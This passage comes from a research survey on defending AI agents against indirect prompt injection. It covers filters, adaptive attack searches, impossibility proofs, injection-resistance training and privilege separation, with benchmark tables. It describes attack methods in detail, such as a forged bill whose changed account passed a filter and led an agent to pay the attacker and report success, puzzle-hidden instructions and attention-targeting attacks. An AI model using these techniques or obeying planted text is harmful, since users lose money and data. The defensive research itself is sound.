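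DataFilter is a language model fine-tuned to read the user's request alongside the tool's output and reproduce that output without any injected instructions. Knowing the request should help, since an instruction to pay someone is normal in a bill but odd in a hotel review.

*F*(*x*) is what remains of a planted text *x* after filtering. The agent then carries out *S*(*u*, *F*(*x*)) instead of *S*(*u*, *x*), and a harmful action stays in the reachable set *R*(*u*) if even one text gets through in a form that still triggers it. Lowering the filter's threshold leaves fewer such texts but also deletes more harmless ones. Anthropic describes the same trade-off in the classifiers that block misuse of its Claude Fable 5 model, where a wider "safety margin" stops more harmful requests and more harmless ones.

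### Why most alarms are false

Attacks are rare in most of what an agent reads. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000 of the addresses searched.

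Let π be the share of pages that carry an attack, *d* the share of attacks the filter catches, and *f* the share of clean pages it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are real is then

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose a filter catches 99 percent of attacks and wrongly flags one clean page in a thousand. Over the whole archive, it would raise about 9,600 real alarms and 1.2 million false ones, so only one alarm in 126 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the filter could flag at most about eight clean pages in a million. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches networks for break-ins, and concluded that false alarms, not missed attacks, limit such software's performance.

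The figure of one in 124,000 is certainly too low, because a keyword search misses attacks that use other words. It also averages over the whole web. If one email in a hundred sent to a wealthy target carried an attack, 91 percent of the same filter's alarms would be real.

A false alarm may delete something an agent needs for its task, which does more harm than wasting an analyst's time. The risk also grows with the length of the document. If a classifier wrongly deletes one sentence in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, a clean page of 200 sentences has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one.

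Crude filters do far worse than the one in this example. More than half of the phrase matches that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl were harmless, and many came from tutorials, documentation and news about prompt injection. Google reported a similar scan in April 2026 and also found that most of the initial matches were harmless.

### Six rounds of revision

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers hundreds of queries and, for attacks on filters, the filters' confidence scores. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence the agent has or what the user has asked for. This attacker can post text where the agent will read it and count the successes, much as a thief can count payments arriving in his account. The same text has to work for every user request that leads the agent to read it.

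The search starts from attacks already in the literature, ranked by how often they succeed. In each of six rounds, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the five best attempts so far, infers what kind of defence might be stopping the others, and writes one new text. The benchmark plants that text, runs the defended agent, and adds the result to the ranking. It reports only the best of the new texts, even when a starting attack did better and a real attacker would use that instead. Its figures therefore sometimes fall below those for the static attack.

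Ma and colleagues ran this search against ten defences on five models, using 389 cases from AgentDojo's Banking, Slack and Travel suites. Four of the defences were filters, two were prompting methods, and four restricted what the agent could do. The table gives attack success for the filters, with clean utility on GPT-4o-mini for comparison.

| Filter | GPT-4o-mini: clean utility | GPT-4o-mini: static attack | GPT-4o-mini: AutoDojo | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AutoDojo | DeepSeek-v4-Flash: AutoDojo | GPT-5.4-mini: AutoDojo | Claude Haiku 4.5: AutoDojo |
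|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 34.7% | 16.5% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 30.1% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 4.6% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Protect AI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 6.4% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 26.5% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 1.5% |

On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but the revised attacks succeeded 28 percent of the time. Revising the attacks also raised their success rate from 12.6 to 33.4 percent against DataFilter, and from 7.2 to 15.4 percent against Protect AI's detector. PromptGuard made little difference to either kind of attack.

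The filters still gave some protection. Without one, the better of the two attacks succeeded in 58.6 percent of cases on GPT-4o-mini, about twice the rate against PIGuard. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, PIGuard cut the better attack's success rate from 50.4 percent to 4.6 percent. But it also stopped the agents from doing much of their ordinary work, lowering clean utility by 23 to 44 points depending on the model. DataFilter's results are more encouraging. It reduced the better attack's success rate by a third to a half on four of the five models, and didn't lower clean utility by more than about five points on any model.

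A static test alone would have made DataFilter look much more effective than it was. On DeepSeek-v4-Flash, DataFilter cut the static attack's success rate from 22.6 to 2.3 percent, but the revised attack texts still worked in 14.7 percent of cases.

Deleting part of an attack can help the attacker. The static attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in one case out of 389 with no filter, but in eleven with Protect AI's detector in place. Ma and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps the detector removed sentences that would have helped the model recognize the attack and left the command. Eleven cases are not many, but they are a reason not to assume that filtered text is at most as dangerous as the original.

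Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attacker reached 26 percent success in just two rounds, and doubling the limit from six rounds to twelve raised the rate only from 28 to 30.8 percent. Using either of two DeepSeek models instead of Gemini to write the attacks lowered the rate by about two or three points. Ma and colleagues separately tested a stronger target, DeepSeek-v4-Pro, which resisted more than 90 percent of static attacks without a filter. Adding PIGuard stopped all the static attacks, but revised attacks still succeeded 8.2 percent of the time, and clean utility fell from 89.5 to 54.4 percent.

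When the attacker also received PIGuard's scores and the reason for each failure, success fell from 28 to 23.4 percent. Ma and colleagues found that the attacker's model then wrote mainly to get past the filter, and its texts became less persuasive to the agent. Passing the filter and persuading the agent partly conflict, at least for an attacker with six tries. Nasr and colleagues' search also received the filters' scores, but it had enough queries to achieve both.

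### When the user leaves the decision to a document

Success also depended on how much the user had left open. Ma and colleagues sorted the user tasks into three kinds:

- A fully specified request names the action and all its details, as when a user asks the agent to change her address and gives the new one.
- A request with open parameters names the action but leaves some details to a document. Paying a bill whose amount and account number appear in a file is an example.
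- A request with an open action leaves even the choice of action to outside text, as when a user tells the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

AutoDojo's success rates on GPT-4o-mini, with all ten defences included, were as follows.

| Defence | Fully specified (127 cases) | Parameters open (238 cases) | Action open (24 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| *Prompting* | | | |
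| Reminder | 23.6% | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| Spotlighting | 33.1% | 51.7% | 70.8% |
| *Filters* | | | |
| PromptGuard | 30.7% | 56.7% | 75.0% |
| PIGuard | 17.3% | 31.1% | 54.2% |
| Protect AI | 3.9% | 18.5% | 45.8% |
| DataFilter | 20.5% | 38.2% | 54.2% |
| *Limits on actions* | | | |
| Progent | 3.1% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| DRIFT | 3.9% | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| ROPE | 3.1% | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

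Protect AI's detector looks strong on fully specified requests and weak on open-ended ones. If a user has asked the agent to change her address, an injection has to turn the agent towards a different task, and text that does this tends to sound like a command. If she has told the agent to do whatever a to-do list says, the attacker can add an item that looks like all the others, and a filter that searches for instructions aimed at an AI won't detect it.

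Open parameters give the attacker a similar opportunity. In one banking case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. PIGuard deleted nearly all of the static attack, which addressed the AI directly. AutoDojo's version was written as a bill with a small fee and a notice that the payee's account had changed. PIGuard let it through unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill was settled. Of the 109 attacks that beat PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, 74 were on tasks with open parameters.

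The figures for open actions come from four user tasks, three of them in the Slack suite, so they may partly reflect peculiarities of those tasks. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with twelve open-action tasks. Two of its suites showed the same order. In the third, which covers everyday errands, undefended GPT-4o-mini did what the attacker wanted more than 66 percent of the time, regardless of what the user had specified. This may be because the agent, according to its logs, made much the same tool calls for every kind of request in that suite and so encountered the injections just as often.

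The two prompting methods did not change the pattern. Progent, DRIFT, ROPE and CaMeL, which restrict the agent's actions in different ways, mostly removed it. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, attacks succeeded at most 11 percent of the time for every kind of task on the three main models. On the other models, the one clear exception was Progent on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, where five of the 24 attacks on open-action tasks worked. For many of these tasks, Progent and DRIFT infer from the user's request that the agent needs only tools that read, so no wording can get it to send money. The same restriction would presumably also stop the agent from carrying out the tasks on the genuine to-do list.

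Wang and colleagues call requests like these context-dependent tasks. They found that many defences look good on existing benchmarks because the defences suppress the outside text that such tasks need. A filter that deletes whatever resembles an instruction scores well as long as the benchmark contains few instructions that the user wanted the agent to follow.

### What the detectors have learned

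If filters respond to an attack's style rather than its purpose, they should also reject harmless text in that style. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five filters. They measured how often each filter rejected ordinary safe prompts and how often it rejected 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". They also removed those words from the 113 prompts and ran the filters again.

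| Filter | Ordinary safe prompts rejected | Safe prompts with trigger words rejected | Same prompts, trigger words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns are the better comparison because the prompts are otherwise the same. Trigger words account for 30 percentage points of Protect AI's rejection rate but only 11 of Lakera Guard's. Lakera Guard still rejected nearly half of the prompts without trigger words, so something else about those prompts must have caused the rejections. Deepset's filter rejected almost all prompts with or without trigger words, so its figures are of little use for measuring their effect.

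These false alarms don't measure how many attacks the filters miss, but the two errors probably have a common cause. A classifier that has learned to associate certain words with attacks will tend to give a lower score to an attack that lacks them, as AutoDojo's forged bill did. More varied training data should help with both errors. Ma and colleagues expect that training a filter on AutoDojo's texts would make it stronger, but point out that an attacker could then rerun the search against the new version.

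### Limits that better training would not remove

Filters are usually much smaller than the models they guard, because all text has to pass through them and a large filter would be slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that a filter can fail because it has less computing power than the model it guards.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that anyone can create quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that looks like a string of random digits. Language models use random digits to choose their words, so the attacker substitutes the puzzle for those digits in a text generator, which then produces a prompt that reads like any other. The target model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows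 the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time. If time-lock puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe, such a filter cannot distinguish these prompts from harmless ones.

The proof requires a target model specially built to recover and solve the puzzle. It therefore shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but leaves open whether a good one could protect a particular assistant. An earlier version of *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but added that cryptographers have seen contrived weaknesses turn into real thefts. In practice, a filter may miss anything that the agent can decode and the filter cannot.

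*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them cannot make every output safe if it also leaves safe prompts unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly. The proof assumes that prompts form a continuous space and that each has a danger score, with safe prompts scoring below some limit. A continuous filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave a prompt exactly at the limit unchanged, because safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to that prompt. Under stronger assumptions, the filter also fails in a region beyond the limit.

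The theorem may not matter much for real filters. Text changes in discrete steps, and changing one digit of an account number can turn a safe bill into a theft. Bhatt and colleagues also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't cover classifiers that reject text. They offer a version for finite sets of prompts, in which a rewriter that makes every prompt safe must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. But a rewriter is supposed to do that, because a bill with its injection removed should look like a bill that never had one.

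*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves a third result, which holds however slow the filter is allowed to be. If a model can produce any finite string, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always determines whether a given output breaks it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would eventually do harm when run is not, so every filter for the second ban misjudges infinitely many outputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a filter errs in practice, and exact filtering remains possible in principle if outputs have a maximum length. Emails have one, so the obstacles to filtering them exactly are the computation needed to judge them correctly and facts that the text doesn't contain.

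### What filters are good for

Simon Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, argues that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is "effectively worthless" as a security measure because an attacker will search for the remaining 1 percent. That is true of attackers who search, but most of the injections now on the web come from people who don't.

In Khodayari and colleagues' data, 54 templates account for 95 percent of the injections, and 99 percent of the injections directly tell the AI to drop its task. A simple filter should catch most of them. The sample exaggerates this uniformity because searching for known phrases misses attacks that are worded differently. But Google's scan, which also used typical phrases to pick out candidates, found little sophistication among the attempts it confirmed. Many weren't malicious and came from website owners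 trying to keep AI crawlers away, improve their search ranking or play a joke.

Current models ignore most of the injections found on web pages. Khodayari and colleagues tested the injections they had found on 13 models, and smaller models obeyed at most 8 percent of them when given the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was about 1 percent or less. So the filter catches attacks that would mostly have failed anyway. It may matter more as attackers improve. Google also counted 32 percent more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

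Filters are also easy to add, because developers don't have to retrain the agent or redesign its tools. Anthropic uses classifiers to scan all the outside content that its Chrome extension reads, and lists them alongside model training, limits on permissions, blocked sites and confirmation of risky actions. Such layers can reduce risk without fully blocking a route of attack. In tests where Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, attacks succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them, according to VentureBeat's report on Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The figures do not separate the effect of classifiers from that of the other safeguards. Anthropic has said that even a 1 percent success rate is a "meaningful risk" for an agent that uses a browser.

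If a filter misses 10 percent of attacks and the model obeys 10 percent, only 1 percent get through if the two layers fail independently. This requires that the attacks the filter misses are no more persuasive to the model than the rest. An attacker who adapts looks for texts that both evade the filter and persuade the model. AutoDojo found such texts within a few rounds, but success fell when the attacker concentrated on the filter, which suggests that these texts are rarer than texts that do only one.

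### Can a filter remove an action from the reachable set?

An input filter can change what an agent can do if it lets very little through. If the filter passed only a number, an attacker couldn't use an email to make the assistant send out a bank statement, because a number can't express that instruction. The attacker could still inflate the electricity bill. Such a strict filter limits what outside text can express instead of detecting attacks, which brings it close to privilege separation. An assistant that received only numbers couldn't summarise an inbox.

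The evidence suggests that filters that pass ordinary prose do not put harmful actions out of reach. Every filter that Ma and colleagues or Nasr and colleagues tested left harmful actions reachable in some cases. A failed search does not prove that an action is unreachable, since people in Nasr and colleagues' competition succeeded where the automated search had failed.

No experiment is needed to show that a filter that judges only the text can't reliably distinguish one of the three attacks on the bill-paying assistant from a legitimate email. A forged notice that the electricity company has changed banks can be identical to a genuine one except for the account number, so the filter must either block genuine notices or sometimes pass forged ones. Better training would not help, because the email doesn't reveal who owns the account.

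The filter could look the number up in a list of verified accounts, but then the protection comes from the list, and checking the payment itself is simpler than judging every email that might lead to one. Amer and colleagues similarly conclude from computability theory that a monitor able to see and stop each action before it happens can enforce any ban on named actions exactly, whatever text led to them.

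## What does training a model to ignore planted instructions change?

Unlike filters, safety training changes the model's weights, so that the model follows the developer and the user and treats everything else it reads as material to work on. A perfectly trained agent could read any email without obeying instructions planted in it, even if nobody had recognised the attack in advance.

### Teaching a model which text to obey

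In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) proposed a defense based on the remedy for SQL injection, in which developers give a language model its instructions and its data as separate inputs. StruQ, short for structured queries, uses ordinary software as a front end to join the two inputs with reserved delimiters and delete any copies of those delimiters from the data. To teach the model what the delimiters mean, Chen and colleagues started with a base model, which could continue text but had not yet learned to follow instructions. They trained it on both normal examples and examples with an extra instruction in the data, where the correct answer ignored that instruction.

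The only firm guarantee comes from the front end, which keeps the real delimiters out of the data. The rest of the defence depends on what the model has learned. In the original tests on Llama, hand-written attacks worked less than 2 percent of the time. GCG, the gradient-guided search that swaps fragments of a string, still worked 58 percent of the time, down from 97 percent without the defence.

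OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, also from 2024, extends the idea to more than two levels. The developer's message outranks the user's, which outranks tool output, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked message when two conflict. OpenAI deployed it in GPT-4o mini.

SecAlign keeps StruQ's delimiters but uses preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of responses. As AIhub's *Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025) explains, each example contains a simulated injection, a desirable response to the real instruction and an undesirable response to the injected one. A simple pair might look like this:

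| Part of the example | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | State the amount due on this bill |
| Data | An electricity bill for £84, with an added sentence asking for a poem |
| Preferred response | £84 |
| Rejected response | A poem |

Let *x* be the instruction and data together, *y*<sub>+</sub> the preferred response and *y*<sub>−</sub> the rejected one. π<sub>θ</sub> gives the probabilities under the model in training, and π<sub>ref</sub> those under a frozen copy from before training. The loss is

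−log σ( β [ log (π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>+</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>+</sub> | *x*)) − log (π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>−</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>−</sub> | *x*)) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The loss rewards a wider gap between the two responses, however the model produces it. Making "£84" twice as likely and the poem 100 times rarer gives the same loss as leaving "£84" alone and making the poem 200 times rarer. A model can therefore lower the loss just by avoiding what the data asks for, without getting better at the user's task.

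Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, gives untrusted input its own role in the model's template. Nasr and colleagues' search attack beat it in 96 percent of cases. Its training recipe, SecAlign++, uses the original model's responses as the preferred responses, as Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) note in *RAISED*.

All these methods train on attacks that somebody wrote in advance or built from templates. Adversarial training uses a second model to generate attacks, and the successful ones become training data for the agent. RL-Hammer is one such attacker model, trained by reinforcement learning like one of Nasr and colleagues' attackers. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes another, which needs only to query the defended system. Mądry and colleagues trained image classifiers in much the same way, but they searched a bounded set of permitted changes. An attacker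 model has to search among all the text it can write, and nobody knows how many successful attacks it misses.

### Re-testing StruQ, SecAlign and the instruction hierarchy

The original tests of StruQ and SecAlign mostly used a single injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of user and attacker tasks. One benchmark had seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, and the other had multiple-choice exam questions. The attack score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the model did the attacker's task.

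They ran a static attack that combined several hand-written tricks, and GCG with access to the model's weights. GCG counts as an adaptive attack because it searches against the trained model itself. A further version also imitated the reserved delimiters, using ordinary tokens (the fragments a model splits text into) that the model represents in nearly the same way but the front end does not delete. Each cell below gives the score for language tasks, then for exam questions.

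| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Clean score | Static attack | GCG | GCG with imitated delimiters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.65 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.80 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.48 / 0.34 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.88 |

Both defences stopped most static attacks. SecAlign also gave some protection against an attacker who had the model's weights, though much less on exam questions. The GCG figures come from only 50 and 25 cases. The undefended model faced the same search, so the difference is better evidence than Zhan and colleagues' results on agents that the defence makes attackers search harder.

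The trained models were also worse at ordinary tasks. The original evaluations did not show this because they compared both the defended and undefended models with an older OpenAI model. When Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a judge preferred SecAlign's answers 36 percent of the time and StruQ's 22 percent.

GPT-4o mini, with its instruction hierarchy, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on the attacker's tasks under the static attack. Without the attack, it scored 0.71 and 0.73 on the user's tasks, so it did the attacker's work about as well as the user's. This result depends on how the test labelled the data, because the hierarchy would not rank the injected text below the user's instructions if that text arrived inside the user's message.

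Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, investigated why GCG had almost never worked in SecAlign's own tests. They ran the search on 50 examples, using either replacements suggested by the gradient or random ones, and the two did equally well when averaged over several runs. The gradient was giving the search almost no help, much as in the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke, so GCG's failure was weak evidence that no working attack texts existed.

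Their own attack, ASTRA, starts from a different loss. For each token it writes, a language model assigns weights to all the earlier tokens, and many components called attention heads do this in parallel. If *J* is the set of positions that hold the attacker's instruction and *A*<sub>*h*</sub>(*j*) is the weight that head *h* gives to position *j*, the attack minimises

Σ<sub>*h*</sub> *w*<sub>*h*</sub> ( 1 − Σ<sub>*j* in *J*</sub> *A*<sub>*h*</sub>(*j*) ).

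The loss is zero when every head it includes attends only to the attacker's instruction. The weights *w*<sub>*h*</sub> are larger for heads whose changes most affect the chance of the attacker's target output, and the attack ignores the least sensitive 75 percent of heads. The attack uses this loss for 350 steps, then ordinary GCG for the last 150.

Pandya and colleagues tested the ASTRA attack against the SecAlign defense in 40 cases. With 20 adjustable tokens, ASTRA succeeded in 20 percent of cases on Llama-3 and 75 percent on Mistral. With 35 tokens, it succeeded in 72.5 and 82.5 percent. Ordinary GCG also improved with the longer string, to 45 and 70 percent. The 20-token limit is arbitrary for an attacker who can write a whole web page. Against StruQ, running GCG and then trying ASTRA on the cases where GCG failed succeeded in 31 of 40 cases on Llama-3 and 38 of 40 on Mistral.

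This attacker knew the model's weights and the user's entire prompt, which Pandya and colleagues admit is often unrealistic, and only had to make the model print a word. Narisetty and colleagues report that later work by the same group achieved success rates of 85 to 95 percent on prompts that were not used to develop the attack, so knowing the user's prompt matters less.

### New training methods in 2026

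Training a model to ignore planted instructions can also teach it to distrust anything a tool returns. In an example from Dhouib and colleagues, a user told an agent to change a password without further help. The original model fetched the verification code through its tools and changed the password. The trained model stopped at that step and asked the user for the code.

Their method, RAISED, tries to preserve what the model did before. A frozen copy of the model invents tool-using tasks, many of which require following genuine guidance in a tool's output. It solves them and then writes injections for them. A second copy learns to match the frozen copy's next-token probabilities, by minimising

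Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *q*<sub>*i*</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>θ</sub>(· | *h*<sub>*i*</sub>′) ).

Here *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the frozen model's distribution at position *i* when it read the clean text, and *h*<sub>*i*</sub>′ is what the new model reads, which may include an injection. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they match. If the loss were zero for every text an attacker could plant, planted instructions would have no effect. Training can only push the loss toward zero on the injections it samples, which the model wrote itself here.

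He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, instead train the agent to reason before each tool call. The agent must point out anything in the latest output that tries to redirect it and check that its next call follows from the user's request. The request is a better reference point than the attack's wording because the attacker cannot change the request. An attacker model generates the training attacks and gets extra reward for strategies it has not used before.

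A third approach uses the model's own mistakes to train it. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues planted injections in recorded agent runs and sampled the model's next actions, some of which obeyed the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote explanations of why the correct action was better. The model learned to write such an explanation before acting.

The table shows results on AgentDojo. The two versions of Meta SecAlign's method and the new methods started from the same models within each row.

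| Method and model | Test | Untrained | Meta SecAlign's method | New method | Clean utility, untrained and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISED, Gemma-4-12B | Static | 39.5% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 84.5%, 83.5% |
| RAISED, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | Static | 11.7% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 48.5%, 50.2% |
| Task alignment, Qwen3-4B | Static | 33.3% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 61.9%, 60.8% |
| Task alignment, Qwen3-4B | Adaptive | 32.1% | 12.5% | 2.9% | 61.9%, 60.8% |
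| Task alignment, Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 14.2% | 5.0% | 3.8% | 48.5%, 45.4% |
| Self-reflection, Llama-3.1-8B | Static | 7.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% | 27.8%, 37.1% |

RAISED improves on SecAlign++ mainly by preserving more of the model's useful work. On AgentDyn, whose tasks often need guidance from outside text, Gemma's utility without attacks was 61.7 percent before training, 45.6 percent after SecAlign++ and 60 percent after RAISED. But Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED only against static attacks, and StruQ and SecAlign had also looked nearly perfect against those.

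He et al. ran six adaptive attacks on 40 cases. The strongest succeeded 57.5 percent of the time against undefended Qwen3-4B and 7.5 percent after task-alignment training. The averages in the table are harder to interpret. The researchers chose cases that the undefended model was known to fail, yet the six attacks succeeded in only 32 percent of them on average, so several of the attacks were weak. Ma et al. found a similar pattern on GPT-4o-mini without a defence, where RL-Hammer, PISmith and two other adaptive attacks reached at most 23.1 percent and AutoDojo reached 52.4 percent. A low success rate for weak attacks doesn't show how well the agent would resist a stronger one.

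Wang and colleagues also used RL-Hammer, training a new attacker against each model on the InjecAgent benchmark. The attack success rate climbed above 60 percent against Meta SecAlign but finished below 20 percent against the self-reflection models. On Qwen3-8B, the rate was 17 percent with the full method and 65 percent when the explanations left out the comparison with the model's own mistakes. Those explanations still restated the user's goal and identified the injection, so checking an action against the user's goal may be less useful than He and colleagues' results suggest, at least when the model has not also learned from its errors.

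### Can training on more attacks make an agent weaker?

In November 2026, Help Net Security reported that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks had become easier to hijack (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The article described a paper on PIPETTE, a training system. The PIPETTE researchers work at the same three universities as He and colleagues, who had raised the same problem in June.

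PIPETTE ran two attacker models against Qwen3-4B on 560 training tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282. PIPETTE then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each attacker's working attacks and tested both copies against three unseen attacks. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 cases and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

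"Easier to hijack" here means easier than the agent trained on the smaller collection, not easier than an untrained one. The collections differed in which attackers they came from as well as in size. The gap of eight cases in 40 could be partly chance, although the agent trained on the larger collection was easier to hijack in three of the four set-ups tested.

According to the researchers, an attacker model that finds a working trick keeps using it. Both attackers had checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording, and RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capitalization. An agent that trains on thousands of versions of one trick learns to resist that trick.

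An earlier experiment by He and colleagues gives some support. They trained Qwen3-4B on a mix of static attacks and attacks from RL-Hammer. The average success rate over five unseen families of attacks fell from 33.3 to 19.6 percent, but the rate for one unseen family rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent, and the agent lost 12 points of utility on tasks without attacks. PIPETTE rewards its attacker for new techniques instead of new wording. Against a model trained with it, adaptive attackers with about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10 percent of the 40 cases, according to Zorz.

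### Do stronger models resist better by default?

Recent commercial models resist most of the attacks in published tests, even without an added defence. AutoDojo's attacks worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 less than 2 percent of the time, and the flagship models Mellafe Zuvic tested attempted the forbidden call far less often than cheaper ones. Huang, Payne and colleagues report in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to injections that had worked on GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B. But in networks of agents, even GPT-5 struggled to resist attacks, and a single malicious message could spread through more than 100 agents.

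In static AgentDojo tests of small, open, untrained models, the more capable models often did worse. These results can be compared only within a study because set-ups differ between studies.

| Study | Model | Clean utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (self-reflection) | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 7.6% |
| | Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 10.9% |
| | Qwen3-8B | 60.8% | 17.0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.5% | 13.5% |
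| | Qwen3-4B | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| Dhouib and colleagues | Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 48.5% | 11.7% |
| | Gemma-4-12B | 84.5% | 39.5% |

In each study, the model that completed more of the users' tasks also completed more of the attackers' tasks. Skill probably explains part of this. Suppose a model attempts 40 percent of planted tasks. If its completion rate on those attempts rises from 30 to 90 percent, the attack success rate rises from 12 to 36 percent, even though the model is no more inclined to follow planted instructions.

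The pattern has exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B, a larger open model, had an attack success rate of only 5.8 percent in Dhouib and colleagues' tests. On InjecAgent, which mostly tests single steps, Gemma followed 1 percent of the basic injections and Nemotron followed 26.7 percent, although Gemma was the more vulnerable of the two on AgentDojo.

Greater capability alone doesn't seem to make models resistant. Commercial models' low attack success rates more likely come from training to resist injection, perhaps helped by a better grasp of what the user wants. Outsiders can't separate the two effects without versions of the same model that lack the training. The rates also depend on the attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked fairly resistant until CAISI wrote new attacks for it, and Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 that rise steeply when attackers can retry.

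### Is a reliable disposition as good as a limit?

Training leaves the bill-paying assistant's tools and permissions as they were and changes only how readily the model misuses them. In some of the failures that He and colleagues inspected, the model wrote that a planted instruction was untrusted and then made the call anyway. Their training rewarded whole runs and did not check that each action agreed with the reasoning before it. Switching off the self-reflection model's written reasoning raised the success rate of static attacks from 1 to 14 percent without changing the model's permissions.

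Narisetty and colleagues conclude that a defence inside the model can reduce the number of incidents but doesn't set an upper limit on it. A defender of training could reply that a reliable enough disposition does change what the agent will do. An honest accountant is able to steal from the firm, but the firm is much safer than with a dishonest one. If an outcome counts as reachable only above some practical threshold of likelihood, a reliable enough model would even make harmful transfers unreachable. Limits on authority can also fail, through a software bug or a wrong entry on an allow-list. And training can help where a tool limit does not, as in the 17 percent of AgentDojo cases where the user's task needs every tool the attacker wants.

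The reply is right in principle, but nobody has shown that a model is that reliable. Forty failed attacks with no successes would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as high as about 7 percent. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about three million failed attacks with no successes, and the result would apply only to attacks like the ones tested. An engineer can read the code that enforces an allow-list, but cannot yet read a model's weights to confirm that it will refuse planted instructions. The accountant comparison also leaves out that an attacker can practise on a private copy of the same model.

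Even a model that perfectly ignored planted instructions would still pay a convincing forged bill.

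## How does privilege separation take actions away from an attacker?

Designers who use privilege separation assume that any model that reads an attacker's text may obey it, so they build the rest of the system so that little harm follows if it does. Willison, commenting on Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, goes further and argues that anyone who gets text into a model's context should be treated as controlling everything the model writes next, including its tool calls.

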